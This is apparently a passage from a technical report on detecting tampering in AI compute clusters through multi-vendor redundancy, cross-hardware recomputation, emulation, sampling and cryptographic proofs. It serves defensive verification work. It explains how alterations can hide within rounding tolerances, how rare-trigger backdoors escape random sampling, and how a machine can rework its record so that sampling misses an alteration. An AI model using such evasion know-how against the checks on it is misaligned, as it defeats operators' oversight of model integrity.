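Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

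Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed. The statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not after rounding.

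Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about five years later, gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs voting together, which is about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about one in a million, more than 600 times lower than for one.

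#### The objections and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They made several objections:

- The development process was too casual, and a stricter one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it. Their programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and nobody had shown by experiment that a stricter process reduces simultaneous failures.
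- A later UCLA experiment found very few identical faults. The reply was that this experiment had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed together. Faults that look unrelated can still make two programs fail on the same input.
- The task was too small to allow much diversity. Knight and Leveson answered that both experiments were small by industrial standards. UCLA's specification was longer partly because it prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for different solutions.
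- Two programs that fail in different ways should not count as a failure of the whole system, because their answers disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no usable answer has still failed.

The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a later NASA-led experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to their reply, the experiment, in which Kelly took part, used 20 programs written with a method close to UCLA's and reached the same conclusion about independence. The criticism that student programs may not represent professional work is still fair, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested.

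The last objection is more persuasive for tampering than for aircraft, because an operator looking for tampering can stop the job and investigate, which makes two different wrong answers a useful warning. However, an attacker who controls both machines can make the wrong answers match, whereas accidental faults sometimes produce different ones.

The experiment concerned programming mistakes, so its numbers don't carry over to compromised vendors, but it does make independence a poor default assumption. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption for systems that must almost never fail. An operator similarly has no practical way to confirm that the risk to a three-vendor fleet is 1 in 8,000.

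### What a second vendor costs

Adding a second brand of accelerator requires much more new software than adding a second server brand with the same accelerators, which requires little, because much AI software depends on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Frameworks such as PyTorch hide many of the differences, but engineers still have to rewrite and tune any code written directly for NVIDIA's chips and check that the models behave the same way.

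Stolarski and colleagues put the average price of a GPU server at nearly $170,200 in the second quarter of 2026, so 50 servers would cost about $8.5 million and 1,000 about $170 million. The other figures in this example are assumptions.

| Extra cost over four years | Assumption | 50 servers | 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porting software | Five engineers for one year, at $400,000 each | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
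| Lost volume discount | 3% of the purchase price | $0.3 million | $5.1 million |
| Firmware and operations | Two more staff, at $300,000 a year each | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Total as a share of server cost | | 55% | 6% |

Eight-GPU servers cost more than the average, so the percentages would be smaller for them. The pattern should hold, because porting and staffing costs grow much more slowly than the fleet. The table also leaves out delays. Stolarski and colleagues describe shortages in which vendors ration components and buyers order further ahead, so a customer who splits an order may wait longer for both halves.

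Porting may become cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, and that language models have greatly reduced this cost. Someone still has to check whether the ported version gives the right results.

Each vendor also has its own firmware releases, reference values and revocation tests. Adding a second server model as complex as the DGX B200 would roughly double the number of firmware items to track. If the same small team then falls behind on updates, the cluster may become easier to attack, so a second vendor is a poor choice for an operator that already struggles to patch the first vendor's hardware.

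#### Anthropic's three hardware platforms

The AI company Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Tensor Processing Units. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives capacity and geographic reach, not security, as the reasons. It describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Bug | Cause | Effect | Specific to one platform? |
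|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, from 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | No |
| Corrupted output, from 25 August | A faulty configuration on Tensor Processing Unit servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Yes |
| Faulty word selection, from late August | A hidden bug in the compiler for Tensor Processing Units | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared from consideration | Yes |

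The compiler bug shows how much platform-specific work using several vendors' hardware can involve. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different words as most probable. Anthropic had worked around one symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast approximate sorting method. That bug occurred only with certain models and batch sizes, and switching on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, and comparing outputs across hardware can reveal this kind of difference.

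Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to have no single cause. Anthropic says every infrastructure change needs careful validation across all platforms and configurations. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) commented that he hadn't appreciated how much complexity the mix of platforms added.

Two of the three bugs would not have happened on a cluster without Tensor Processing Units, though other hardware has its own bugs. Splitting the fleet also had a benefit, because a compiler bug on one platform could not affect models running on the other two. The most worrying part for security is that Anthropic took more than a week to identify obvious corruption on one platform. An attacker who changed results more subtly might go undetected for longer, because results normally differ between platforms.

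### Evidence from real attacks

Knight and Leveson's work and Anthropic's both studied accidental faults, and neither describes a mix of vendors that stopped deliberate tampering. Known attacks and flaws give some indirect evidence about where a mix would help.

iLOBleed, the implant found in 2021, was built for HPE's management controllers. A fleet that also contained other brands would probably have kept those servers out of its reach. Supermicro's flawed update checks would likewise have exposed only the Supermicro part of a mixed fleet, although no attack using them was known.

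Attackers exploited CVE-2024-54085, a login flaw in AMI's software. Buying from two server makers that AMI supplies would have given no protection if both server models ran the affected software. These cases suggest that buying from several vendors can limit attacks on a maker's own firmware but does little against attacks on shared firmware. This is an inference from which products were affected, since there is no record in these cases of a mixed fleet that fared better in an attack than a uniform one.

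### Finding shared parts before buying

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for causes that could defeat several redundant parts at once and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts independent. An operator can do the same before signing a contract with a second vendor.

1. Write down the attack that the second vendor is meant to limit, and decide whether its machines will split the work or repeat it. An operator worried only about stolen weights can probably stop here.
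2. Ask both vendors for a parts list for the exact server model. It should name the makers of the accelerator, host processor, memory, BMC chip, network cards, drives and TPM, as well as the foundries and the assembly plant.
3. Ask for a software list too. For the boot firmware and the BMC, it should give the supplier, the open-source code underneath and the version. Ask who holds each signing key. Public records may not fill the gaps: IlSoftware.it noted that no complete public inventory existed of the servers affected by CVE-2026-97631.
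4. Borrow or buy one server of each model. Read its inventory through the BMC, open the case and compare the parts with the lists.
5. Put the two servers side by side in a table and mark every match. For each match, note whether one attack would work on both or would need separate work for each.
6. Add the operator's own systems to the table. If one administrator account, update server or management network controls both fleets, an intruder who takes it over can reach every machine, whatever its brand.
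7. Look for a cheaper way to remove each serious match. Separate administrator accounts cost little, and the first vendor may offer a different network card.
8. Price the second vendor against what remains, including porting and staff.
9. Put the important differences in the contract and require notice of any change. A vendor short of parts may switch to the supplier the operator was trying to avoid.

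Steps 2 to 6 might take one engineer a few weeks, most of it spent waiting for answers. At an assumed $8,000 a week, four weeks would cost $32,000, less than 2% of the porting cost in the example above.

If a vendor refuses to name its suppliers, the operator should assume that the vendors share the unnamed parts, because there is no evidence that those parts are independent. If the source of most of the firmware remains unknown, the second vendor may still be worth having for price or supply, but the operator shouldn't count it as a security control.

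## Comparing results computed on different hardware

Running the same job on two vendors' machines reveals tampering only if the operator can distinguish its effects from rounding differences. Accelerators of different models usually return slightly different numbers for the same calculation even when they work correctly, and a single accelerator's results can change slightly after a software update. The operator therefore needs either a tolerance, the largest difference to accept as rounding, or a way to predict the rounding exactly.

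### Why the order of addition matters

AI hardware stores most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a limited number of significant digits. Most additions therefore require rounding, and the order of the additions affects how much is lost to it. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. Near that value, FP16 can represent only multiples of 32.

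- (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 gives 1, which is correct.
- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) gives 0. The sum in brackets is −65,503, which FP16 cannot represent. It becomes −65,504, and the 1 disappears.

Most of an AI model's running time goes to multiplying matrices, which means adding up long lists of products, so these differences arise throughout a calculation. Most are tiny, but a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which comes next. The rest of the text may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

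The order of addition depends on the chip, the kernel and the batch size.

NVIDIA's accelerators multiply matrices in tensor cores, circuits that add products in fixed groups and in an order that software cannot change. Badash and colleagues found that Ampere's FP16 tensor cores add 16 products in two stages. The newer Hopper tensor cores add all 16 at once and keep one more bit of precision. For a short calculation whose exact answer is 0.002, an A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0.

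A kernel here is a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator, not the core of an operating system. It determines how a long sum is split among the tensor cores and how the parts are combined. A new software version may use a different kernel. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that moving from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1–5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100.

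The batch size is the number of requests a server processes together. It affects the shape of the matrices, and the software may choose a different kernel for a different shape. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other requests never affected a result, but their number often did. When the model was reading a prompt, the effect of batch size disappeared above about 4,000 tokens. When it was generating text, longer sequences made the result more sensitive to batch size.

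### Randomness and configuration

These differences look random to someone who doesn't know the configuration. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) treat them as inherent to GPUs and write that even repeated runs on the same GPU can differ. Cankaya's results suggest that this is too pessimistic for inference (running a trained model). On seven NVIDIA products, ten runs with the same software, input and batch size gave exactly the same internal values every time.

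Two physical versions of the A100 also matched each other, and the H100 matched the H200. The A100 and A40 did not match, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. An operator should therefore record each accelerator's exact model, not just its generation.

Cankaya did find one source of true randomness, in kernels that use atomic additions. In these kernels, different parts of the chip add their partial sums to one memory location as soon as they finish, so the order of the additions depends on timing, which varies from run to run. This affected some models with integer-quantized weights, which are stored with fewer bits to save memory and time. One version of the Qwen3-8B model gave different results on repeated runs with one kernel and identical results with another, so an operator can sometimes remove the randomness by changing a setting.

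Configuration can probably also explain most of the 80 different answers, because the batch size on a busy server changes constantly. Karvonen and colleagues note that kernels designed to give the same result at every batch size remove much of the variation on fixed hardware.

An operator with two accelerators of the same model can therefore expect identical results, provided the software and batch size also match and no kernel uses atomic additions. Even a one-bit difference is then worth investigating. But an exact match does not rule out a trojan that the vendor built into both accelerators. To find one, the operator has to compare results from different hardware, and there are three main ways to do so.

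### Accepting differences within a limit

TAO is a system for customers who do not trust the company that runs their model. It checks each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, separately and accepts the result if the difference from a second run is within a limit. Yao and colleagues set this limit in two ways.

They calculate one limit from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. For a sum of n numbers, the worst-case error is at most

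(n − 1)u ÷ (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

Here u is the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause, about 0.00000006 in the 32-bit format FP32. For 4,097 numbers that are each 1 or −1, the formula allows an error of about 1.0. An error that large would occur only if nearly every rounding went in the same direction. A probabilistic version, which holds with at least 99.93% confidence, replaces n − 1 with roughly 4√(n − 1) and allows an error of about 0.06 in the same example.

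The other limit comes from measurement. The team ran 50 inputs per model on different GPUs, recorded how far the results of each operation differed, and multiplied the largest differences by three as a safety margin. For language models and similar networks, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones.

The team then tested its own system against a simulated attacker who knew the limits and could make small changes to the intermediate values to change the model's final answer. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The ranges cover targets of different difficulty.

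| Limit | BERT-large (text classification) | ResNet-152 (image recognition) | Qwen3-8B (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated, worst case | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Calculated, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attacks on the measured limits failed even when the limits were three times looser, and 1,000 honest runs caused no false alarms. This is good evidence for measured limits, although it comes from a single method of attack. With about 1,250 targets per model, a true success rate of around 0.2% could also have produced no successes.

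The tests used FP32, but large models usually run in formats with 16 bits or fewer, which have larger rounding errors. An operator using those formats would have to measure new limits. The machines used for the measurements also have to be trustworthy, because a tampered accelerator among them would widen the limits.

Checking single operations also helps to locate a fault. If two results differ too much, TAO divides the calculation into parts, finds the first part whose output exceeds its limit, and divides that part again. With 1,000 operations and ten parts per round, three rounds isolate one operation. If the calculated limit cannot settle the dispute, several independent machines repeat the operation and vote using the measured limit. An operator who owns all the machines can use the same search without the vote.

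### Comparing tokens from the same random seed

Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, needs no intermediate values. It relies on how tokens are selected when a language model generates text. The model scores every possible next token, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is determined by a starting number called a seed. Someone with the same seed can reproduce the noise, so any remaining difference must come from the model's scores.

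Suppose a trusted run produces these totals:

| Token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5.02 | 0.30 | 5.32 |
| dog | 4.90 | 0.41 | 5.31 |
| fish | 2.10 | 0.20 | 2.30 |

The trusted run chooses "cat". If the server under test chose "dog", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it chose "fish", the gap is 3.02, which is much harder to explain by rounding. Token-DiFR calculates this gap for every token and averages it over a batch, with a cap so that one extreme value doesn't dominate. The checker compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

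In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The method detected a model with 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999.

AUC stands for "area under the curve" and measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a random batch from an altered server scores higher than a random batch from an honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value above 0.999 means that the honest batch would score higher in fewer than one pair in 1,000. The AUC doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

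Four-bit quantization is fairly easy to detect because it changes almost every weight. Token-DiFR also detected a wrong seed, a compressed working memory and a small change in the amount of random noise, but detecting these could take a few thousand tokens. A backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase would leave ordinary text unchanged, so the check would miss it unless the sample contained that phrase.

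Karvonen and colleagues also offer a more sensitive version that compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values. It needed two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization with the same AUC. However, it does not check how the server chose its tokens, so a dishonest server could write any text, run the model over it afterwards and submit valid fingerprints. An operator worried about altered outputs should therefore compare the tokens as well.

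### Predicting every bit

If a checker knows exactly how the original accelerator rounds, they can use software on an ordinary processor to imitate it step by step. The software's result should match the original in every bit, so the comparison needs no tolerance.

NVIDIA does not publish all the details of its tensor cores, so researchers have worked them out from experiments. Badash and colleagues gave a tensor core large numbers that cancelled each other out, together with some very small ones. If the small numbers survived unchanged, the chip had added the large ones to each other first. The team repeated this with different groups of numbers and so reconstructed the order of addition. Their software then reproduced the results of 100,000 random 16 × 16 matrix multiplications bit for bit. They left using it in a complete model for future work.

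Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did this for Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 36 layers. Besides the tensor cores, the emulator had to copy several other sources of rounding:

- the chip's built-in approximations of functions such as the exponential, which Cankaya recorded for every possible 32-bit input
- the order in which each kernel combines its partial sums
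- the points at which the software converts a number to a shorter format
- cases where the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition, so that the chip rounds once instead of twice

The emulator matched the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. Cankaya also tested an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, at a length of 4,000 tokens. The emulator and an A100 produced the same 71 million intermediate values. A pass through all 36 layers on an A100 also matched.

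These matches depend on knowing which kernel the GPU ran. For a 256-token input on an L40, the emulator exactly matched the results from one NVIDIA kernel library. But PyTorch used another library by default, and between a quarter and nearly three quarters of the values differed in most steps of the feed-forward block. Cankaya solved this by cataloguing which kernel the default library uses for each matrix shape. The main remaining mismatch was on the H100 with 100-token inputs, where NVIDIA's software used an undocumented kernel for one step and 37.9% of that step's values differed. The emulator matched the H100 on longer inputs, including in confidential-computing mode.

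To make a result reproducible, the operator has to record:

1. The exact accelerator model.
2. The exact weights, in the quantized form that the server used.
3. How the software divided the model among accelerators, both for reading prompts and for generating text.
4. The versions of all relevant software, and any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at every step. If a server mixes prompt reading and text generation in one step, the record also needs the type and length of each request.

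Reproducing the choice of tokens also requires the random seed and sampling settings. For comparison, the operator can store a hash of the last layer's output for the final token instead of all the intermediate values, because that output depends on the calculations before it.

Most of this information changes only with an update, but the batch size changes all the time. Kernels that give the same result at every batch size would remove the need to record it, but an auditor could then no longer use the results to check how many requests the server was processing. With ordinary kernels, secretly adding requests to a batch may change the rounding, which could allow the auditor to detect them.

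The study tested only NVIDIA accelerators, although other researchers have examined AMD's equivalent circuits in a similar way. The emulator handles only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no new kind of arithmetic, but has not emulated one. The study also doesn't cover training, which is probably harder to check because some common training kernels use nondeterministic atomic additions. A company that wants to check its training this way could choose deterministic alternatives from the start.

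### Which results hold across vendors

| Study | Where the original results came from | What the check compared them with |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Four NVIDIA GPU models | Other NVIDIA GPUs |
| Karvonen and colleagues | NVIDIA A100 and H200 | A trusted run on NVIDIA GPUs |
| Badash and colleagues | Three generations of NVIDIA GPUs | Emulation on an ordinary processor |
| Cankaya | Four NVIDIA GPU models | Emulation on an ordinary processor |

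The original results all came from NVIDIA chips, but an emulator can check them on another company's processor. A trojan that occasionally made a GPU return wrong numbers would be unlikely to have the same effect on an Intel or AMD processor running the emulator. Emulation therefore gives an operator with only NVIDIA accelerators an independent check on their arithmetic, though it cannot yet compare an NVIDIA accelerator with another vendor's.

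*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared chips from two vendors by running the language model Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090 and measuring the average difference between the internal values. It then compared a quantized version on the RTX 5090 with the full model on the M4.

| Values compared | Average difference, same model | Average difference, quantized model |
|---|---|---|
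| 64 | 0.009 | −0.022 |
| 256 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| 1,024 | 0.003 | −0.019 |
| 3,584 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

With a tolerance of ±0.01, every honest result passes and every quantized one fails. Wang and colleagues also use a looser tolerance of ±0.02 for results they check on a blockchain. With that tolerance alone, the quantized model would pass in the last two rows. An average is a weak test because positive and negative errors cancel out, so the team adds three criteria that compare the size and digits of individual numbers. They report that the combined criteria cleanly separate honest results from quantized ones.

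This shows that a comparison between vendors can work, at least for a large change such as quantization. But it covers only one model and one pair of devices, a PC processor and a consumer graphics card. None of these tests compares NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators with those of AMD, Google or Amazon, so the operator of a cluster that adds a second vendor would have to measure how much their results differ without tampering.

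### What a wider tolerance lets through

A check that accepts more kinds of hardware needs a wider tolerance, which lets more tampering go undetected. Suppose honest results from an A100 and an H100 differ by at most 0.002, while those from an A100 and another vendor's chip differ by up to 0.01. A single tolerance for the whole fleet would have to be 0.01, so an attacker on the H100 could change a result by 0.008 without detection. A separate tolerance for comparing the A100 with the H100 would catch most changes of that size.

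In tests with the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues set the range of honest results using both A100 and H200 servers. A small change in the amount of random noise was then harder to detect than when the server and the checker both used H200s.

Cankaya measured how detectable different changes are when a checker uses an H100 to repeat work done on an A100, without emulation. Each ratio below is the difference a change causes divided by the normal difference between the two chips. A ratio near 1 means the change can't be distinguished from rounding errors.

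| Change | Reading a prompt | Generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Different 4-bit quantization format | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Different attention software (tested in both directions) | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Different batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Different kernel for the same quantized weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A check that tolerates the numerical differences between hardware would detect a switch to another quantization format but not a few extra requests in the batch. Many of these smaller changes would be visible on identical hardware or with an exact emulator.

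The best figures for how much tampering a tolerance can hide come from *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), which studies the related problem of verifying quantized model files that people download and run on their own computers. An independent party can repeat the quantization from the original weights and compare the files. But rounding can differ between Arm and x86 processors, or between compiler settings, so two untampered files may not be identical. In one comparison, 0.22% of the weights differed, most of them only slightly.

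Liu and Tsai then altered randomly chosen weights by one step, the smallest possible change to a stored 4-bit value. They tested how many such edits a statistical check would miss in a model with 1.1 billion 4-bit weights.

| What the checker has to allow for | Smallest share of altered weights it detects | Edits that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One known pair of build environments | 0.02% | About 200,000 |
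| Any of five pairs | About 0.2% | About 2 million |
| No variation, because everyone uses a setting that gives identical files | A single weight | None |

Allowing for five pairs instead of one gave an attacker about ten times as much room. These figures describe stored weights, not the results of running a model, so they don't apply directly to comparisons between accelerators. In both cases, though, the attacker has room because the checker must accept every difference that an honest machine might produce.

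The number of hidden edits is also a poor measure of the harm they can do. Liu and Tsai made changes to the weights for a single token, each too small for their statistical checks to detect, and got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

This does not necessarily contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that no attack got past their measured limits, because the two teams tested different things. Yao and colleagues compared the intermediate values of a particular calculation, while Liu and Tsai looked for unusual changes in a stored file. A checker who reran the "hot" prompt with the original weights might well notice the different answer, but would first have to choose that prompt.

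Where possible, it is better to remove the variation than to tolerate it. In Liu and Tsai's main test, one compiler setting made the Arm and x86 files identical, with no measurable loss of quality. A checker could then detect any edit by comparing hashes. For accelerators, the equivalent is to recompute on the same chip model with the same settings, or on an exact emulator. Comparing results across vendors still requires a tolerance when nobody has emulated their chips.

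### Setting up a comparison

1. Give the checking machine its own copy of the weights and inputs, and verify their hashes. If both machines load the same altered weights, their results will agree.
2. Run a job twice on one machine with a fixed batch size. If the results differ, look for a kernel that uses atomic additions and replace it if possible.
3. Repeat the job on another accelerator of the same model and require an exact match. This finds a fault or an alteration in one unit.
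4. Repeat it on different hardware. Use an emulator if one exists for the chip and the model. Otherwise, measure the honest differences and set a separate tolerance for each pair of chips, each AI model and each number format.
5. Test the tolerance with altered runs, including a quantized model, a wrong seed and a few edited weights. If an alteration passes, the operator knows that the check does not cover it.
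6. Measure again after every software update that changes the kernels. Keep the old tolerance for checking old results, because a single wider one for both versions would give an attacker more room.

When a comparison fails, the operator should first check that the recorded configuration was correct, since a wrong batch size or library version can look like tampering. If it was, comparing intermediate values can show which operation went wrong, and repeating that operation on a third machine can suggest which of the two accelerators to remove.

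## Deciding how much to recompute, for inference and for training

A comparison covers only the results the operator recomputes. Recomputing everything at least doubles the computing bill, so most operators will recompute only part of the work. How much they need to recompute depends mainly on how many results an attacker would have to alter.

### Two runs, three runs or a sample

With full duplication, two machines do every job. With triplication, three machines do every job and the operator accepts the answer that at least two of them give. With sampling, the operator accepts each result at once and later reruns a random selection of jobs on another machine.

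The table assumes a fleet of 1,000 GPU servers at the average price of about $170,000 each.

| Method | Total computing | Extra servers | What the operator can do on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duplication | 2 times | 1,000 ($170 million) | Withhold the result and run the job a third time |
| Triplication with a majority vote | 3 times | 2,000 ($340 million) | Accept the majority answer and keep working |
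| Sampling 1% | 1.01 times | 10 ($1.7 million) | Investigate the machine and recheck its recent work, some of which people may already have used |

A majority vote fails if two machines return the same wrong answer. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a design from the company Gensyn, replaces the vote with a referee that finds the first operation on which two machines disagree and repeats only that operation. The referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one machine is honest. An operator with a small trusted computer to act as referee can therefore settle a dispute with two runs instead of three. The method works only if honest machines produce results that are identical in every bit.

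Checking generated text can take less accelerator time than generating it. A language model writes one token at a time, which uses an accelerator inefficiently, but a checker already has the whole text and can process all its tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that checking has three to five times the throughput of generation.

The check saves work only on the generated tokens, because the original machine also reads the prompt in parallel. Cankaya cites an average request of about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 generated ones. For such a request, the check would still require roughly 71–83% of the original work. It also rounds differently from the original run, so the comparison must allow for small differences. In Cankaya's tests, the check could not reveal a changed batch size.

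### What a random sample can find

Suppose an attacker has altered a share p of all results. A randomly chosen result is unaltered with probability 1 − p, and k independent choices are all unaltered with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of finding at least one altered result is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 10% and two checks, the probability of missing everything is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so P is 19%.

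Cankaya uses the example of p = 0.1% and k = 3,200. Since 0.999^3,200 is about 0.04, P is about 96%. P barely depends on the total number of results as long as that total is much larger than k, so 3,200 checks give about the same confidence for a service that answers a million requests a day as for one that answers a billion.

For small shares, 95% confidence takes about 3 ÷ p checks.

| Share of results altered | Checks needed for 95% |
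|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| One in ten million | About 30 million |

In the last row, an attacker could change 100 answers out of a billion, and the operator would have to repeat 30 million to be 95% sure of finding one. With 3,200 checks, the probability of finding one is about 0.03%.

Sampling therefore works well against broad tampering, such as firmware that corrupts numbers at random or a server that secretly runs a cheaper version of the model. It works badly against a trojan that acts only on a rare phrase or for one customer. Repeating the affected request on clean hardware would probably expose the trojan, but a random sample is very unlikely to include that request. An operator can partly compensate by repeating all the results an attacker would most want to change, such as safety tests before a model's release, and sampling the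 rest.

Repeated tampering is also easier to catch than a single act. If the operator checks 1% of results, an attacker who alters 300 of them has a 95% chance of being caught, but one who needs to alter only a single result has a 1% chance.

#### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the attacker cannot predict which results the operator will check. The machine should first commit to its results, for example by sending their hashes, and the operator should then draw the sample. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tested a scheme in which the machine could compute the sample from its own record. They altered an intermediate value of the small language model GPT-2 and kept changing the record until the sample missed the alteration. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, and they needed only three on average even when the sample covered 10 of 25 parts of the calculation.

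The formula also assumes that checking an altered result always detects the alteration. If half of the alterations are small enough to fall within the tolerance, the operator has to replace p with p/2 in the formula.

Finally, the choices have to be independent. Cankaya's 3,200 checks cover 50 batches of 64 sequences each. If a compromised server spoils whole batches, the operator has made only 50 independent choices, and the probability of detecting a 0.1% share falls from 96% to about 5%. Choosing requests from many batches is safer. An emulator can then check one request without recomputing the others in its batch, because their content doesn't affect its result.

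### The cost of checking by emulation

Cankaya also estimates how many ordinary processors an auditor would need to check a sample by software emulation. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Cankaya assumes 100 billion active parameters, one sample a day, and AMD processors that reach 60% of their peak speed of 27 trillion operations a second.

| | Average requests | Very long requests and a larger sample |
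|---|---|---|
| Sequences checked per day | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Tokens per sequence | 6,000 | 100,000 |
| Operations per day | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 6.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Processors before overhead | 3 | 275 according to Cankaya; 457 at 60% of peak speed |
| Processors with tenfold overhead | About 30 | About 2,750 to 4,570 |

The 275 processors in the second case would have to run at full speed, which contradicts the 60% assumption. Cankaya expects imitating the accelerator's order of addition to multiply the work by at least ten, but gives no measured speed. The calculation also leaves out part of the attention step, which becomes important for long texts. About 30 processors is a plausible minimum for average requests, but the conclusion that tens to hundreds would be enough seems too optimistic for the larger case.

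An operator can check for a fault in one unit by recomputing its results on a trusted accelerator of the same model, without emulation. Emulation is worth its overhead when the operator suspects the whole accelerator model. For a service that processes two trillion tokens a day, the smaller sample is about one hundred-thousandth of the daily computing.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a calculation without repeating it. The machine that does the calculation also produces the proof, and if the method is sound, it is practically impossible to construct a valid proof for a wrong result. The checker needs no second accelerator and, in some systems, no copy of the weights.

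The drawback is that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the original calculation, according to Arun and colleagues. Lim and Yong reduce this work by dividing the calculation into parts, committing to the values passed between them and proving only a sample of the parts. The runs in the table used at most eight tokens.

| | TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), all 47 parts | TinyLlama, 7 of 47 parts | Llama-2-70B, 5 of 163 parts |
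|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model in the required form | 88 seconds | 88 seconds | 13.5 hours |
| Committing and proving | 21 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Checking the proof | 17.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Probability of covering one altered inner part | 100% | 11% | 1.9% |

Llama-2-70B also needed 5.4 hours of preparation, which an operator must do once per model. The machine had 2 TB of memory. Most of the figures come from single runs, and the test settings would not be secure in real use. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the method commercially, but they describe its limits in detail.

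Their proof covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. For TinyLlama, this version chose the same next token as the ordinary model about 85% of the time, so a valid proof does not show that an answer from the ordinary model was correct.

Longer texts may be less of an obstacle than some estimates suggest. In Lim and Yong's system, doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, because most of the work depends on the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, but that estimate multiplies the time for one pass through the model by 2,000.

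Proofs are still far too slow for an operator who can repeat the work instead. They may eventually suit an outside customer who has no trusted accelerator and cannot see the weights, but Lim and Yong do not claim that their prototype keeps the weights secret.

### Checking a training run

Training consists of many steps, each of which slightly changes the weights from the previous step. A company can save the state of the run at regular intervals, as checkpoints, and later repeat the steps between two checkpoints.

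1. Save complete checkpoints. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, include the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the random-number state, the step counters and the position in the training data. If any of these is missing, an honest repeat can take a different path.
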